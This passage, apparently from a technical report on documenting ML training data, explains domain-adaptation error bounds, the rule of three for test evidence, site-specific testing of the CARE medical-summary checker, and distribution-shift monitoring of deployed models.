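| Term | What records can add | What unlabelled field data can add | What labelled field data can add |
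|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the training distribution | Whether the test cases were independent and their labels reliable | Nothing | Nothing |
| Divergence, d | Which differences to expect | An estimate | The same estimate |
| λ | A warning that labelling rules differ | Nothing | An estimate, with labelled training data |

To estimate a divergence of this kind, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from field inputs, much as in the "Name That Dataset" game. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is always right. At 2, ½d is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Compton and colleagues' linear classifiers identified the hospital behind a chest X-ray almost perfectly, so the bound would be of no use there, even for a linear model using the same features. The model might still work at the new hospital, but the theorem could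 not rule out failure.

Finding the best possible classifier is usually infeasible, and a weaker one makes the divergence look too small. The full theorem also adds an allowance for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. This allowance alone is about 0.68 for a linear classifier with 999 features and a million unlabelled examples from each place. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) also criticises the theorem because it covers only two classes and its divergence is hard to estimate.

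The term λ is the main reason unlabelled data cannot show whether the documented data cover the operating conditions. Suppose two hospitals receive identical notes, but one counts past self-harm as a positive case and the other does not. The divergence is 0, yet a model trained at one hospital will make mistakes at the other. A record of the labelling rules would reveal this difference, which no number of unlabelled notes could do. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes more generally that reducing the divergence may not help if no model does well in both places.

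A developer with enough labelled field data to estimate λ could also directly measure the model's error in use, so they would not need the bound.

### What a run of successful tests proves

Direct measurement has a limit of its own. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Failure rates that would make this less than 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence, which leaves

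p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, after 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than about 1%. To support a claim of one failure in a million, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

The approximation is poor for very small n, but the exact formula still works. Even if SMIRK's three successful stops for a stationary pedestrian were independent random tests, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

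The rule holds only for the distribution the tests sample. Suppose a pedestrian detector passes 3,000 tests, all in daytime. Its daytime failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If 10% of its use is at night and it misses half the pedestrians then, its overall failure rate is at least 5%, and more daytime tests would not reveal this. Including a few night scenes helps only a little, because 30 successes at night are consistent with a nighttime failure rate of almost 10%.

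The tests must also be independent. A thousand frames from one drive past the same pedestrian are closer to one test than to a thousand. Test results alone do not show how the tests were chosen or whether they overlap, so anyone applying the rule needs a record of where each test case came from.

### Testing at the site of use

Developers can avoid part of the coverage problem by testing a model where people will use it. A hospital, for example, needs evidence only about its own patients. If staff test the model on a random sample of their ordinary cases, the rule of three applies to that hospital's distribution of cases.

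*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows what local testing can add and what is lost without it. CARE checks medical summaries written by a language model. One part flags important source sentences that the summary may have omitted. Developers set its thresholds to keep the average share of omissions it fails to flag at or below 15%, with 95% confidence, which requires at least 19 labelled documents. This minimum follows from the same arithmetic as the rule of three, since 0.85¹⁹ is about 0.046, just under 5%.

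The guarantee assumes that the documents used to set the thresholds and the documents processed later come from the same population. Bedi and colleagues broke this assumption by applying thresholds set on one dataset to another, using five datasets that ranged from conversations with doctors to research articles. Although the guarantee no longer applied, the average share of missed omissions stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other.

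This is encouraging, though the thresholds had a wide margin for error. On their original datasets, they missed only 2.0% to 10.4% of omissions on average. To be this cautious, CARE flagged 62% to 72% of the original sentences for clinicians to review on three of the datasets. Another part of CARE, which flags unsupported statements, had a smaller margin. When Bedi and colleagues set its threshold on short hospital records and used it on long ones, 17.5% of summaries had an unsupported statement that it failed to flag.

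The guarantee also depends on who wrote the labels. Bedi and colleagues used labels from GPT-5, then checked some documents against the judgements of two clinicians. On the doctors' conversations, CARE missed 3.3% of the omissions labelled by GPT-5, 6.7% of those labelled by one clinician and 21.0% of those labelled by the other. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 15 documents. Still, a hospital would need to know that "15%" refers to omissions as labelled by GPT-5.

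Bedi and colleagues recommend recalibrating the thresholds with local examples in each new setting. This is practical for a tool that checks summaries, where staff can label a sample before relying on it. It is harder for a braking system, because the dangerous cases are rare and nobody can stage them safely on public roads. Even a good local test goes out of date when conditions change.

### Monitoring and the records it needs

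Monitoring extends local testing over time. The software library dashi, by Fernández-Narro and colleagues, divides health data into batches by date or hospital and measures how far apart their distributions are, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This comparison doesn't require labels or a model, so it can give an early warning, but it cannot show whether a change does any harm. To assess harm, dashi trains simple models on each batch and tests them on the others. This requires known outcomes, which in medicine may arrive months later.

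Monitors can also check each input as it arrives, but those that look only for unfamiliar inputs may miss a kind of failure that Hodge and colleagues describe. The developer's choice of settings may leave the model unable to recognise a traffic sign even when the training data include plenty of images of it. The sign is inside the ODD and resembles the training data, so such a monitor has no basis for flagging it. Hodge and colleagues want systems to keep checking their safety requirements in use and to log any violations, which can invalidate the safety case.

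A data record used for monitoring should include the distribution of each important condition in the training data, especially if the hospital or company running the monitor cannot obtain that data. Dates, devices and software versions help staff trace an alarm to a likely cause.

The selection rule matters because training data may differ from ordinary cases from the start. In the fictional hospital's X-ray collection, 30% of patients had pneumonia, compared with 5% of adults who had X-rays there. A monitor that compared new patients with the training data would raise an alarm on its first day, even though nothing at the hospital had changed. Staff could trace the alarm to the selection rule, but they would still have to find out whether the model overestimates the risk of pneumonia.

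New cases need provenance records too, because a monitor cannot detect a swap in disease rates between two hospitals without a record of which hospital each case came from. Anyone who labels new cases to measure accuracy must also know the original labelling rule. Otherwise, a lower score could mean either that the model has become less accurate or that the new annotators define the disease differently.
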